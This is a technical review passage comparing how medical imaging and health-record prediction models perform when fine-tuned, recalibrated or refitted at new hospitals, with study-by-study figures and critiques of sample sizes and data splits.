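The mammograms came from five makes of machine. If women with cancer were imaged on one make more often than healthy women were, a fine-tuned model could have raised its score by recognising the machine, as the 2018 pneumonia models did. A later test makes a large effect of this kind less likely. *The performance of overseas-trained AI models on Australian screening mammograms* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested the fine-tuned GMIC and GLAM on 660 separate cases that Australian radiologists use to test themselves. GMIC had a sensitivity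 of 85.5% and a specificity of 85.3%, and GLAM had about 80% on both measures. For GMIC, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.71, compared with 0.70 in the first study. The paper gives no results for the source models on these cases, so the test supports the fine-tuned GMIC's performance but doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improved it.

None of the healthy women in the first study had benign lesions. The gain could be different when the task is telling benign lesions from cancer, which is a large part of a screening radiologist's work.

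### Breast cancer in lymph nodes

Pathologists examine lymph nodes from the armpit to see whether breast cancer has spread. Surgeons often remove only the sentinel nodes at first, which drain the area of the tumour. If these contain cancer, or if the disease is advanced, surgeons may perform an axillary dissection, removing as many of the armpit nodes as they can.

Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, tested a Dutch model at a hospital in Linköping, Sweden. The model detects cancer in digitised slides of sentinel nodes. They measured AUROC for whole slides and a lesion score, which is the share of cancerous areas the model finds, averaged over rates of ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false detections per healthy slide.

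| Swedish test slides | AUROC, source model → retrained | Lesion score, source model → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel nodes: 17 with cancer, 34 without | 0.929 → 0.972 | 0.744 → 0.774 |
| Axillary nodes: 7 with cancer, 10 without | 0.898 → 1.000 | 0.503 → 0.758 |

Only the AUROC gain on axillary nodes was statistically significant (P = .019), and it is based on only 17 slides, seven with cancer and ten without. Pairing each cancer slide with each cancer-free slide gives 70 pairs, and the source model ranked about seven of them in the wrong order. Two of the cancer slides showed lobular cancer, a common type that looks different from the others under a microscope. When Jarkman and colleagues left those two out, the source model's AUROC was already 1.000, so all its ranking errors involved one or both of these slides. Another sample of 17 slides could easily have given a different result.

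Lobular cancer also explains most of the source model's lower AUROC on sentinel nodes. It accounted for 35% of the Swedish sentinel slides with cancer but only 12% of those in the Dutch test set. Without the lobular slides, the source model's AUROC on Swedish sentinel nodes was 0.992, slightly higher than on the equivalent Dutch slides. Since the model had trouble with lobular cancer rather than with Swedish slides in general, lobular slides from any hospital might have helped.

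The drop in false detections is much better evidence that retraining helped with axillary nodes. The team ran both models on 259 other axillary slides, from 24 patients whose nodes were free of cancer. The source model made 9,088 false detections (35 per slide), and the retrained model made 327 (1.3 per slide). The source model often misclassified dead fat and reactions to foreign material as cancer. A sentinel node operation can leave both in the armpit, and many patients have had one before their axillary dissection.

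To correct this, the team first trained a preliminary model and ran it on the training slides. They marked the healthy areas that it mistook for cancer, then included more of those areas when training the next model. This method, called hard negative mining, suits a hospital that knows what kind of false alarm it wants to remove. The training set included only 30 axillary slides, but these held far more information than 30 yes-or-no labels, because a slide can supply thousands of small image patches and a pathologist had outlined the cancer on every positive slide.

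The retrained model detected cancer in all 24 cancer slides in the two Swedish test sets, but it labelled 18 of 43 healthy slides as containing a small metastasis. Since its AUROC was close to 1, a stricter rule for calling a slide positive might remove many of these false alarms. The model also found a small metastasis that the hospital's pathologists had missed.

The team also tried continuing training from the source weights on Swedish slides alone, but got the best validation results by training on Swedish and Dutch slides together, which they could do because the Dutch slides are public.

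### Lung nodules on CT

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of localized fine tuning in the performance of segmentation and classification*, also mixed local and original data, but kept the total amount the same so that any gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount. They trained a model on 880 nodules from a public collection of CT scans to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones. For each of two Chinese datasets, HB and XZ, they then replaced half of the public nodules with 440 local ones and trained the model again. They did the same with a second model, which outlines nodules, and used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely its outlines overlapped with radiologists' outlines.

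| Measure | HB, before → after | XZ, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, malignant or benign | 0.812 → 0.851 (P = .011) | 0.668 → 0.724 (P = .096) |
| Sensitivity | 76.7% → 84.9% | 61.9% → 68.4% |
| Specificity | 77.2% → 73.0% | 61.5% → 71.3% |
| Overlap of outlines | 0.444 → 0.593 (P = .021) | 0.486 → 0.601 (P = .048) |

The AUROC gain was larger at XZ than at HB, but only the HB gain was statistically significant, probably because HB had the larger test set (523 nodules versus 345). At HB, the fine-tuned model found more malignant nodules but also wrongly flagged slightly more benign ones. A shift in the scores could explain part of that change, but not the rise in AUROC.

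Better labels may explain some of the gain. In the public collection, "malignant" meant that radiologists had rated the nodule as suspicious on the scan, while the two Chinese sites used diagnoses from pathology. The source model had therefore learned to predict radiologists' opinions but was tested against pathology. As with the San Diego pneumonia model, fine-tuning introduced local images and a better reference standard at the same time.

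The data split may also have inflated the gains. The team counted the training and test sets in nodules, not patients, and many patients had several nodules. HB had 963 nodules from 541 patients, and XZ had 785 from about 250. If nodules from the same patient went into both sets, the fine-tuned models had an unfair advantage on the test.

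## Gains in models that read patient records

When a hospital fine-tunes an imaging model, much of the effort goes into labeling. Labels for a model that reads patient records often take almost no work, because the record later shows whether the patient died, went to intensive care or had a dangerously low sodium result. The inputs are harder to handle, because records from two hospitals can contain different variables, whereas radiographs from both are grids of brightness values.

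### Why records are harder to move

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from six American health systems. The systems store their data in a shared format, but only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the source system's records existed at all six. The model's second most important variable was a specific code for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The other five systems recorded vancomycin under more general or more specific codes, so the model did not receive that variable at those systems.

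Hospitals can also differ in how much their staff record, even when their records share a format. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) converted records from a Boston hospital and a Chicago hospital to a common intensive-care format, then moved a model from Boston to Chicago. The first 24 hours of a stay averaged 97 coded items in the Boston test records and 405 in the Chicago ones.

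Preprocessing can go wrong too. Neural networks learn best when their inputs are on a similar scale, so developers usually subtract the average from each value and divide by the standard deviation. They also fill in missing values, often with the median. These statistics are part of the model, but they come from patient data and a developer may not release them. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, assumed that the new hospital would have to calculate its own.

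Scaling inputs by local averages can hide real differences between patients. Suppose creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, averages 80 at the source hospital with a standard deviation of 30. A patient at 140 gets a scaled value of +2. At a kidney hospital where the average is 140, the same patient gets 0, the value for an average patient. In practice the effect may be small. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, scaled the inputs both ways for a model that predicts death and found no noticeable difference in performance. Filling in missing values with a median also hides which tests the doctors chose not to order.

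Many record models can't be fine-tuned in the way described so far, because they consist of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether creatinine is above 130, and outputs a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Training chooses each test by comparing many possible tests across the whole training set, so it can't adjust them in small steps as it does a network's weights. A hospital can recalibrate a tree model or add more trees to it, but hospitals usually refit it, which means rerunning the same training procedure from the beginning on local data. Refitting keeps the developer's design but discards everything the model learned from the source patients.

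### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton compared using a model as is, setting a new threshold, fine-tuning, training only on local data and training on pooled data, all on the same patients. Their models were small neural networks that estimate whether an emergency patient has COVID-19 from 25 routine measurements (five vital signs and 20 blood test results). The data came from four NHS trusts, groups of public hospitals in England. They trained one model at each trust and tested it at the other three, so each as-is and fine-tuned figure below is an average over three imported models. They fine-tuned all the weights on a random half of the local training data, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

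| Trust | Patients for fine-tuning (with COVID-19) | AUROC as is | AUROC fine-tuned | AUROC local-only, twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | about 5,800 (280) | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | about 11,400 (590) | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | about 3,100 (130) | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | about 350 (40) | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Fine-tuning helped everywhere, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. Yang and colleagues report that its advantage over using the model as is was statistically significant overall, though the Bedfordshire test set had only 29 patients with COVID-19, too few to establish a gain of 0.010 there. Oxford's gain may have been small because its fine-tuning data were older than its test data. The cases used for fine-tuning came from the first wave of the pandemic and the healthy comparison patients from before it, while the test patients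 all came from the second wave.

Most of the improvement in sensitivity didn't require fine-tuning. The team aimed for 85%, and at Portsmouth the imported models averaged 67.2% at their original thresholds, 79.2% after the team reset the thresholds on local patients and 80.1% after fine-tuning. At Birmingham, a new threshold raised sensitivity from 71.0% to 88.3%, slightly more than fine-tuning did (86.1%). Raising sensitivity with a new threshold also produces more false alarms, whereas fine-tuning slightly improved how well the models ranked patients. Still, a trust that mainly wanted to miss fewer cases could have got nearly all of the benefit by resetting the threshold alone.

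The paper describes every method as clinically effective because at least 95.9% of the patients each one cleared were free of COVID-19. That percentage is easy to reach when few patients have the disease. At Portsmouth, a model that cleared everybody would have been right for 94.9% of them.

Local-only models beat the fine-tuned ones at three of the four trusts, but they were trained on twice as much data, so the imported weights may still have helped. The results do show that a trust with several thousand labelled patients could build a model at least as good as one it imported and adapted. At Bedfordshire, which had only 705 training patients, the fine-tuned models did better. That would be consistent with imported weights mattering most when local data are scarce, but the test set had 29 cases, so the result could also be due to chance.

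The quality of the imported model still mattered after fine-tuning. Models from Bedfordshire, the smallest source, scored 0.862, 0.885 and 0.852 after fine-tuning at Oxford, Portsmouth and Birmingham, below the average for imported models at each site.

Surprisingly, at three trusts, a model trained on pooled data from all four had a lower AUROC than the imported models used as is. At Birmingham, the AUROC was about the same. This may be because the team scaled the pooled training data together but scaled each trust's test data separately, which put the test values on a different scale from the training values.

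### The same task in Vietnam

Fine-tuning had much more to recover where the gap was larger. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, applied a network trained on Oxford patients to the intensive care units of two infectious-disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. Only 14 of the 25 measurements were available there, so they first retrained the network on those 14. This alone lowered AUROC at Oxford to between 0.784 and 0.803, compared with 0.866 to 0.878 in earlier work using all 25.

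In Vietnam, the network's AUROC was 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, barely better than chance. The best results after fine-tuning on the same 14 measurements were 0.707 and 0.653. Hanoi's best result came from fine-tuning on Ho Chi Minh City's patients. The team trained on each hospital's earliest 20% of patients, set the threshold on the next 20%, and tested on the remaining 60%, or on all patients when the training data came from the other hospital.

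| Tested at | Local training patients | UK model as is | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City, later 60% | 364 from the same hospital | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, all | 322 from Hanoi | 0.577 | 0.656 | 0.608 |
| Hanoi, later 60% | 322 from the same hospital | 0.489 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Hanoi, all | 364 from Ho Chi Minh City | 0.515 | 0.653 | 0.639 |

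Fine-tuning on a hospital's own patients improved on as-is use by 0.145 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.161 in Hanoi, at least seven times the largest gain in England. Only part of this gain came from the British weights. In Ho Chi Minh City, fine-tuning scored 0.043 higher than training from scratch (P = .01). In Hanoi, training from scratch scored 0.012 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a team there without the British model would have done about as well by training on its own 322 patients.

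Hanoi also did as well with the other hospital's patients as with its own, which suggests that the model adapted more to a type of patient, severely ill people in Vietnamese infectious-disease units, than to one hospital. Ho Chi Minh City did better with its own patients (0.707 against 0.656), so some of its gain may have been specific to that hospital. The breathing-tube study lacked this kind of comparison.

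Fine-tuning can raise a model's AUROC only from its as-is value to the best the local data allow. In England, the imported models were already within about 0.03 of the local-only ones. In Vietnam, they were at or near chance, so almost any relevant training helped, but the best achievable score was also much lower. Patients without COVID-19 at the Vietnamese hospitals often had another serious infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which affects the same blood tests and vital signs, whereas many at an English emergency department have something quite different, such as a broken leg. About 350 patients is a small training set, and more might have raised the best achievable score, but the fine-tuned models were not close to being useful. With specificity between 33% and 42%, they would flag around six in ten patients who didn't have COVID-19.

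Yang and colleagues also tried to fill in the 11 missing measurements by matching each Vietnamese patient to similar British patients and blending the British patients' values. This raised the fine-tuned models' AUROC by one to three percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. The method can't give the model new information about the individual patient, because it calculates the missing values from the 14 known ones.

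Some of the poor performance may have come from errors in the data. The lowest haemoglobin in the Vietnamese records was 11 g/L, which is almost impossible in a living patient, whereas 11 g/dL is common. Yang and colleagues suspected a unit error but kept such values to test the models on data as hospitals record them.

### Gains and losses in Chicago

Fine-tuning at one hospital can improve some predictions and worsen others. Burkhart and colleagues started with a network of about a billion weights that had learned general patterns in Boston patient records. They trained a separate copy on Boston patients to predict each of four outcomes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, and ran all four copies unchanged at the University of Chicago. They then trained each copy further on 6,997 Chicago stays and tested it on 53,991 others.

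| Outcome | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Chicago, as is | AUROC in Chicago, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation after the first day | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

The two predictions that had failed in Chicago improved by 0.151 and 0.133, while the two that had held up reasonably well got worse by 0.022 and 0.023. The test set included roughly 1,460 deaths and 13,700 long stays, so chance variation in the test patients is unlikely to explain the losses.

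What each outcome depends on explains the pattern better than the number of training examples does. The Chicago training stays included about 150 deaths and about 140 patients who went on a ventilator after the first day, yet the ventilation model improved a lot and the death model got worse. Burkhart and colleagues point out that death is a distinct, well-documented event, and the signs that precede it may look much the same everywhere. Admission to intensive care depends on a hospital's own rules and on whether a bed is free. A model trained in Boston can learn Chicago's practices only from Chicago data.

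The choice of training period probably added to the losses. The training patients were first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached Chicago, and the test patients over the almost two years from 5 May 2020. Fine-tuning may have taught the models patterns that held for only a few weeks. The Boston model had predicted death no worse in Chicago than in Boston, so for that outcome fine-tuning offered little benefit to offset this.

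Each outcome had its own copy of the network, so a hospital with these results could use the fine-tuned models for intensive care and ventilation and keep the source models for death and length of stay. If it looked only at the average change, a gain of 0.06, it would adopt all four fine-tuned models.

### Training on local records alone

A hospital that can only refit a model, or that doubts an imported one, has to decide whether its own data are enough. Johnson and colleagues tested this by predicting deaths in intensive care, using 50,106 stays at 46 American hospitals. They trained a logistic regression with 82 variables on data from half of the hospitals. At the other hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and actual deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 times the number predicted.

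At the largest test hospital, Johnson and colleagues set aside 500 patients and added local training data 200 patients at a time. At each step they recalibrated the imported model and trained a new model on the local patients alone. They repeated the procedure 50 times with the patients in a different order. The imported model's AUROC stayed at 0.849 throughout, while the local model's rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients. The researchers had expected the local model to overtake the imported one eventually, but it was still 0.053 behind when they had used all the local training data. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

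The experiment didn't include fine-tuning the imported model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on 2,400 patients would have improved it. It does show that a well-chosen imported model can be hard to beat. This one was trained on data from many hospitals, and all 46 sent their data through the same remote-monitoring programme, so missing variables and mismatched codes were less of a problem than usual. The NHS models each came from a single trust, and the local models that beat them were trained on data from 6,000 to 23,000 patients.

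Small hospitals are even less likely to train a useful model on their own data when the outcome is rare. *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning* (2026) describes models of suicide risk for 27 hospitals in Connecticut. At the smallest hospitals, models trained only on local patients had AUROCs close to chance because there were too few suicide attempts to learn from. The paper's method also uses data from other hospitals whose patients have similar risk patterns.

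For kidney injury, refitting on local data worked much better. Song and colleagues trained their boosted tree model on about 88,000 of the source system's 153,821 hospital stays. At one outside health system with 19,542 stays, the model's AUROC for predicting any kidney injury within 48 hours was 0.71, and refitting raised it to 0.83. For predictions 24 hours ahead, the imported model scored between 0.66 and 0.81 at the five outside systems, and the refitted models between 0.83 and 0.89.

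Some of these gains come from repairing the broken inputs. A refitted model can use whichever vancomycin code the local hospital uses, but the hospital could also get that part of the improvement by translating its codes into the ones the imported model expects. Testing the old model again after translation would help the hospital decide how much refitting is worth. Translation wouldn't fix everything, though. Higher haemoglobin went with a higher risk of kidney injury at one system and a lower risk at another, which Song and colleagues traced to a difference in recorded haemoglobin levels among the more severe cases.

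They also proposed a way to predict the loss in performance before collecting any outcomes. Their measure compares how the model's most important variables are distributed at the two hospitals, and it rises sharply when one of those variables is missing. Using the top 13 variables, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the fall in AUROC, and each increase of 0.1 was associated with a further fall of about 0.034. The correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of 18 repeats with other models and source hospitals. But each correlation was calculated from only a handful of hospitals, and Song and colleagues chose the number of variables that made the correlation highest. The measure also doesn't estimate how much of the lost performance refitting will recover.

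More recent kidney-injury models have the same problem. Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, reviewed 13 studies published since 2021 and found AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.87 on outside or later patients, usually lower than on the original ones. One of the 13, *Development and Validation of a Real-time Prediction Model for Acute Kidney Injury*, used a random forest, another kind of tree model, with only 20 variables. Its AUROC was 0.85 on the original patient group and between 0.74 and 0.81 in five outside groups of Chinese patients. Bakhit and colleagues write that it improved after local refitting, but they don't say by how much.

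### Continued pretraining on unlabelled records

A hospital with few examples of an outcome may still have hundreds of thousands of ordinary records, and continued pretraining makes use of them. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested it with a network that Stanford University had trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. The network reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Training teaches it to predict the next code by reducing

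loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where p is the probability the network gave to the code that actually came next. The record supplies the right answer at every step, so nobody has to label anything. Continued pretraining starts from the Stanford weights and carries on with the same exercise using local records.

The network turns a patient's history into a list of numbers, and the hospital trains a logistic regression on those numbers for each clinical outcome, keeping the network's weights frozen. Because the network doesn't predict outcomes by itself, it has no as-is result to compare against. The fair way to test a change to its weights is to fit the same logistic regression before and after continued pretraining and compare the results.

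Guo and colleagues did this at a children's hospital in Toronto and at the Boston hospital that Burkhart and colleagues also used. They predicted eight outcomes, including death, readmission and several dangerous blood results, and compared the network with boosted trees trained only on local data. The table shows the average AUROC across the eight outcomes.

| Labelled admissions | Toronto: local trees | Toronto: Stanford, frozen | Toronto: after continued pretraining | Boston: local trees | Boston: Stanford, frozen | Boston: after continued pretraining |
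|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.575 | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.559 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Continued pretraining added about 0.02 at each hospital when all the labels were used. With 128 labelled admissions, the adapted network came within 0.01 of trees trained on every available label. The frozen Stanford network clearly outperformed local trees when labels were few, but in Boston its lead was gone by 512 labels.

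Collecting these 128 admissions requires a much larger pool when the outcome is rare, because half of them had the outcome wherever there were enough cases. In Toronto, only 92 of 37,960 admissions led to a dangerously low sodium level, so a hospital would need about 26,000 admissions to find 64 such cases. The 128 also excludes the full validation set of several thousand admissions that the team used to tune the logistic regression.

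Some outcomes didn't benefit, which the averages don't show. For predicting stays of a week or more, local tree models trained on all the data beat the adapted network at both hospitals (0.866 to 0.839 in Toronto and 0.831 to 0.823 in Boston). In Boston, the AUROC for readmission fell from 0.695 to 0.673 after continued pretraining, though the estimate is very imprecise.

Local coding also limited the Stanford network, which ignores any code outside its vocabulary. It read 51% fewer coded events in Toronto than a network built there, and 31% fewer in Boston. It still performed well, perhaps because the most common codes carry most of the information. The choice of starting network mattered more. A network pretrained only on the Boston records averaged 0.851 in Toronto when frozen and 0.886 after continued pretraining on Toronto's records, barely above the frozen Stanford network's 0.880.

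Continued pretraining needs a great many records. Guo and colleagues repeated it with different shares of each hospital's training records.

| Share of local records | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stanford network, frozen) | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| 0.1% | 0.879 | 0.828 |
| 1% | 0.876 | 0.830 |
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.838 |
| 40% | 0.898 | 0.844 |
| All | 0.901 | 0.848 |
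| Local network trained from scratch on all records | 0.900 | 0.850 |

The adapted network needed 10% of the records in Toronto, or 40% in Boston, to perform statistically on par with a network trained from scratch on all of them. That was roughly 100,000 patients or more at each hospital. A hospital planning to build its own network could therefore use far fewer records by adapting this one instead. But adapting it on 1% of the records, which is over 12,000 patients in Toronto and over 2,000 in Boston, brought almost no gain at either hospital. A hospital with only a few thousand patients on file would do better to keep the Stanford weights unchanged and train only the logistic regression.

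## How many local cases are needed

A hospital that asks how many cases to label may be asking one of three questions: how many cases fine-tuning needs to reliably beat the unmodified source model (the break-even sample size), at what point more labels stop helping, or how many cases a model trained from scratch would need to do as well as a fine-tuned one. The answers can differ more than tenfold, and most studies address only one.

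### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen cases against the number of cases used to train it. It often follows a power law, at least roughly:

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

In the formula error = a + b × n^(−c), n is the number of local cases, and the error can be a distance in millimetres or 1 − AUROC. The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited local data, because the images lack the necessary information, the labels are inconsistent or the fine-tuning method can't change enough of the model. The second term is the error that more local data can remove. The constant b sets its size, and c sets how fast it shrinks: doubling n multiplies it by 2^(−c). If c is 0.5, halving the removable error takes four times as many cases.

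Suppose that the error, 1 − AUROC, after fine-tuning on n cases is a + b/nᶜ, where a is 0.10, b is 0.40 and c is 0.5. Fine-tuning on 25 cases then gives an AUROC of 0.82, 100 cases give 0.86 and 400 give 0.88. If the source model scores 0.85 without fine-tuning, fine-tuning breaks even on average at (0.40/0.05)² = 64 cases. Getting within 0.01 of the best possible score, 0.90, takes (0.40/0.01)² = 1,600 cases. A model trained from scratch has more to learn, so its b might be 1.2, and it would then need (1.2/0.04)² = 900 cases to match the model fine-tuned on 100. If the source model scored 0.90, fine-tuning by this method would never beat it.

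The power law gives an infinite error at n = 0, so the hospital has to measure the source model's error separately and draw it as a horizontal line. Error can also rise above that line with the first few cases before it falls, and the power law describes only the fall. The formula is also unreliable if later cases differ from earlier ones, or if the team changes its fine-tuning method as cases accumulate, because each method has its own error floor.

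### Fetal head size on a handheld probe

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (October 2026) tested a model without local fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on training sets small enough to make it worse. Gao, Hart and Sullivan trained a small network (130,000 weights) on about 800 hospital ultrasound images from the Netherlands. The network outlines the fetal head, and software computes the circumference from the outline. The researchers ran the model on images from a $1,350 handheld probe at an obstetric clinic in Georgia, USA. The same sonographer also scanned each woman on hospital equipment that day, and the hospital measurement was the main reference standard.

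The average error was 2.3 mm on Dutch images and 16.1 mm on handheld ones, for heads averaging 312 mm in circumference. The handheld frames are taller than they are wide, but the network takes wide images. Stretching the frames to fit the network squashed the heads and gave an error of 49.5 mm. Keeping the proportions cut the error by 33 mm, to 16.1 mm, without any training. The paper attributes about a third of the total degradation to preprocessing, but the share calculated from its figures is about 70%.

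For the fine-tuning experiment, the team traced the skull by hand on images from 28 patients. Ten of the tracings disagreed with the hospital record by more than 10%, so the team used those images only for training and tested on the other 18. They held out each of the 18 in turn and fine-tuned on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 27 of the remaining images, with five random draws at each size, which produced 450 fine-tuned models. The paper's total of 468 runs apparently also includes one run of the unmodified model for each test patient.

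| Training images | Error against hospital record | Error against tracing | Errors above 40 mm | Spread between draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source model) | 17.06 mm | 9.49 mm | 5.6% | – |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 11.79 mm | 10.0% | 19.64 mm |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 10.59 mm | 7.8% | 12.87 mm |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 9.53 mm | 6.7% | 11.35 mm |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 9.53 mm | 4.4% | 8.60 mm |
| 27 | 16.00 mm | 8.67 mm | 3.3% | 5.72 mm |

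The source model's error is 17.06 mm here, not 16.1 mm, because this experiment used a simpler way of keeping the proportions.

Fine-tuning on two images raised the model's error against the tracings by 2.3 mm (P = .002) and nearly doubled the share of very large errors. Every run took 600 training steps, so with two images the network trained on the same two heads 600 times. A shorter run might have done less damage, but a clinic with only two images has no others to use for deciding when to stop.

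Across all the fine-tuned models, error against the hospital record fell by 0.75 mm with each doubling of the training set (P = .0045), and by 0.78 mm from four images upward. But no training set produced a significant improvement on the source model. The best result, with 16 images, was 1.37 mm better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 mm worse to 3.25 mm better. The trend compares fine-tuned models only with one another, and much of the improvement only reversed the harm from training on very few images. On average, fine-tuned models matched the source model at eight images when measured against the hospital record, but only at 27 when measured against the tracings. With 18 test patients, the study could detect only gains of about 3 mm or more, and the paper estimates that confirming a gain of 1.37 mm would take about 60 test patients.

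The reference standard also limited the possible gain. The tracings differed from the hospital record by 10.4 mm on average, so even a network that copied them perfectly would have that much error against the record. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the error by at most 6.6 mm, and training on 16 images achieved about a fifth of that reduction. The annotator, who was not an expert, could see the hospital's figure while tracing, which may have made the tracings agree more closely with the record than they otherwise would have.

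For ten patients, the sonographer had also measured the head on the handheld image. Those measurements differed from the hospital record by 14.4 mm, more than the model's did (12.7 mm). The model always measured lower than the sonographer, by 8.1 mm on average. Adding a constant to each of the model's measurements, estimated from the other nine patients, cut the difference between the model and the sonographer to 3.5 mm (P = .005), about as close as one sonographer comes when measuring the same image twice. Fitting the constant to the hospital record instead raised the model's error against that record from 15.7 to 17.4 mm.

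A clinic that wants the model to match its own sonographer may need about ten paired measurements to set a constant correction, and no fine-tuning. The team tried this correction only after seeing a pattern in the results, so the correction needs testing on new patients.

### From 16 images to 256

Suppose the clinic wants to know what 256 images would bring. Going from 16 to 256 takes four doublings, so extending the trend gives

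15.69 − 4 × 0.75 = 12.7 mm

This would be 4.4 mm better than the source model. Given the slope's confidence interval of 0.27 to 1.23 mm per doubling, the estimate could be anywhere from 10.8 to 14.6 mm.

The calculation also starts from the best result in the table, which was probably partly luck. Starting from the 27-image result instead gives a predicted error of 13.6 mm. The straight line has no floor, so it would fall below the 10.4 mm limit at about 2,000 images and reach zero error at about 32 million. A power law with a floor of 10.44 mm, fitted through the results for 4 and 16 images, has c = 0.26 and predicts 13.0 mm. If the curve had already levelled off by 16 images, which the 27-image result doesn't rule out, the error would stay near 16 mm.

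All of these estimates assume that the next 229 images resemble the first 27, which came from one clinic, one probe and one sonographer. The training settings would probably also have to change, because 600 steps at eight images per step would use each image about 180 times in a set of 27 but only about 19 times in a set of 256.

### Mammograms and blood cells

*Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* (Shen, Margolies and colleagues, 2019) shows a much steeper curve. The team trained four networks on American film mammograms, fine-tuned them on digital mammograms from INbreast, a small public collection, and tested them on 107 images from 31 other women.

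| Women for fine-tuning | Images | AUROC of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 0.87–0.92 |
| 30 | 117 | 0.90–0.94 |
| 40 | 159 | 0.93–0.95 |
| 50 | 199 | 0.93–0.95 |
| 60 | 239 | 0.94–0.95 |
| 72 | 280 | 0.95 |

The gains had nearly levelled off by 159 images. The table has no result for the networks before fine-tuning, so we don't know how many images it takes to improve on them. If they already scored 0.90 on INbreast, fine-tuning on 79 images brought no improvement on average.

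The scores are also hard to generalize to clinical use. The labels were radiologists' suspicion ratings rather than biopsy results, and the team left out images rated "probably benign", which are among the hardest to classify. Judging by the published sensitivity and specificity, the test set had about 30 positive images, so an AUROC of 0.95 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. End2End, a model of the same kind, reached an AUROC of only 0.824 in Australia after fine-tuning on more than 600 cancers.

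The blood-cell study does report the source model's results. In *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation* (2024), Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues trained a network on microscope images from Barcelona and Munich to recognise six types of cell. They then adapted it to eight other collections, using 100 labelled images from each of the four largest, 20 to 25 from three smaller ones, and none from the last, where the network already worked well.

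| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the new collection | 0.48 |
| Source model as is | 0.59 |
| Only the final layers fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| Whole network fine-tuned, original colours | 0.84 |
| Whole network fine-tuned, matched colours | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning on at most 100 images raised accuracy by 0.30. Retraining the whole network did much better than retraining only the final layers, although changing fewer weights usually works better with small training sets. The cells probably looked so different under each laboratory's stain and microscope that the earlier layers had to change. The team selected training images by cell type and tested on all the rest, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and test sets. This overlap would inflate the result.

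Using more images had little effect on overall accuracy but improved the recognition of rare cells. In one collection, basophils made up 1.8% of the cells, so 100 images held about two, and the fine-tuned model found 36% of the basophils in the test images. In another collection, they made up 0.4%, so 100 images would usually hold none or one, and the model found 13%. In both collections, it found at least 96% of the neutrophils, the most common cells.

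### Why positives matter more than totals

The same problem affects much larger datasets. The Canadian chest radiograph study fine-tuned on 4,510 examinations, but a finding present in 2% of them would appear in only about 90.

A simple calculation shows why those 90 matter most. To recognise a finding, the final layer has to learn how the average value of a feature differs between films with the finding and films without it. If the feature has variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is

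σ² × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative films. With 90 positives and 4,420 negatives, the sum in brackets is 0.0113, and the positives account for 98% of it. Discarding nine-tenths of the negatives raises it only to 0.0134. Doubling the positives cuts it to 0.0058. For this finding, 4,510 random examinations are worth about as much as 176 films with it and 176 without. A network learns more than differences between averages, so the figures are only a guide.

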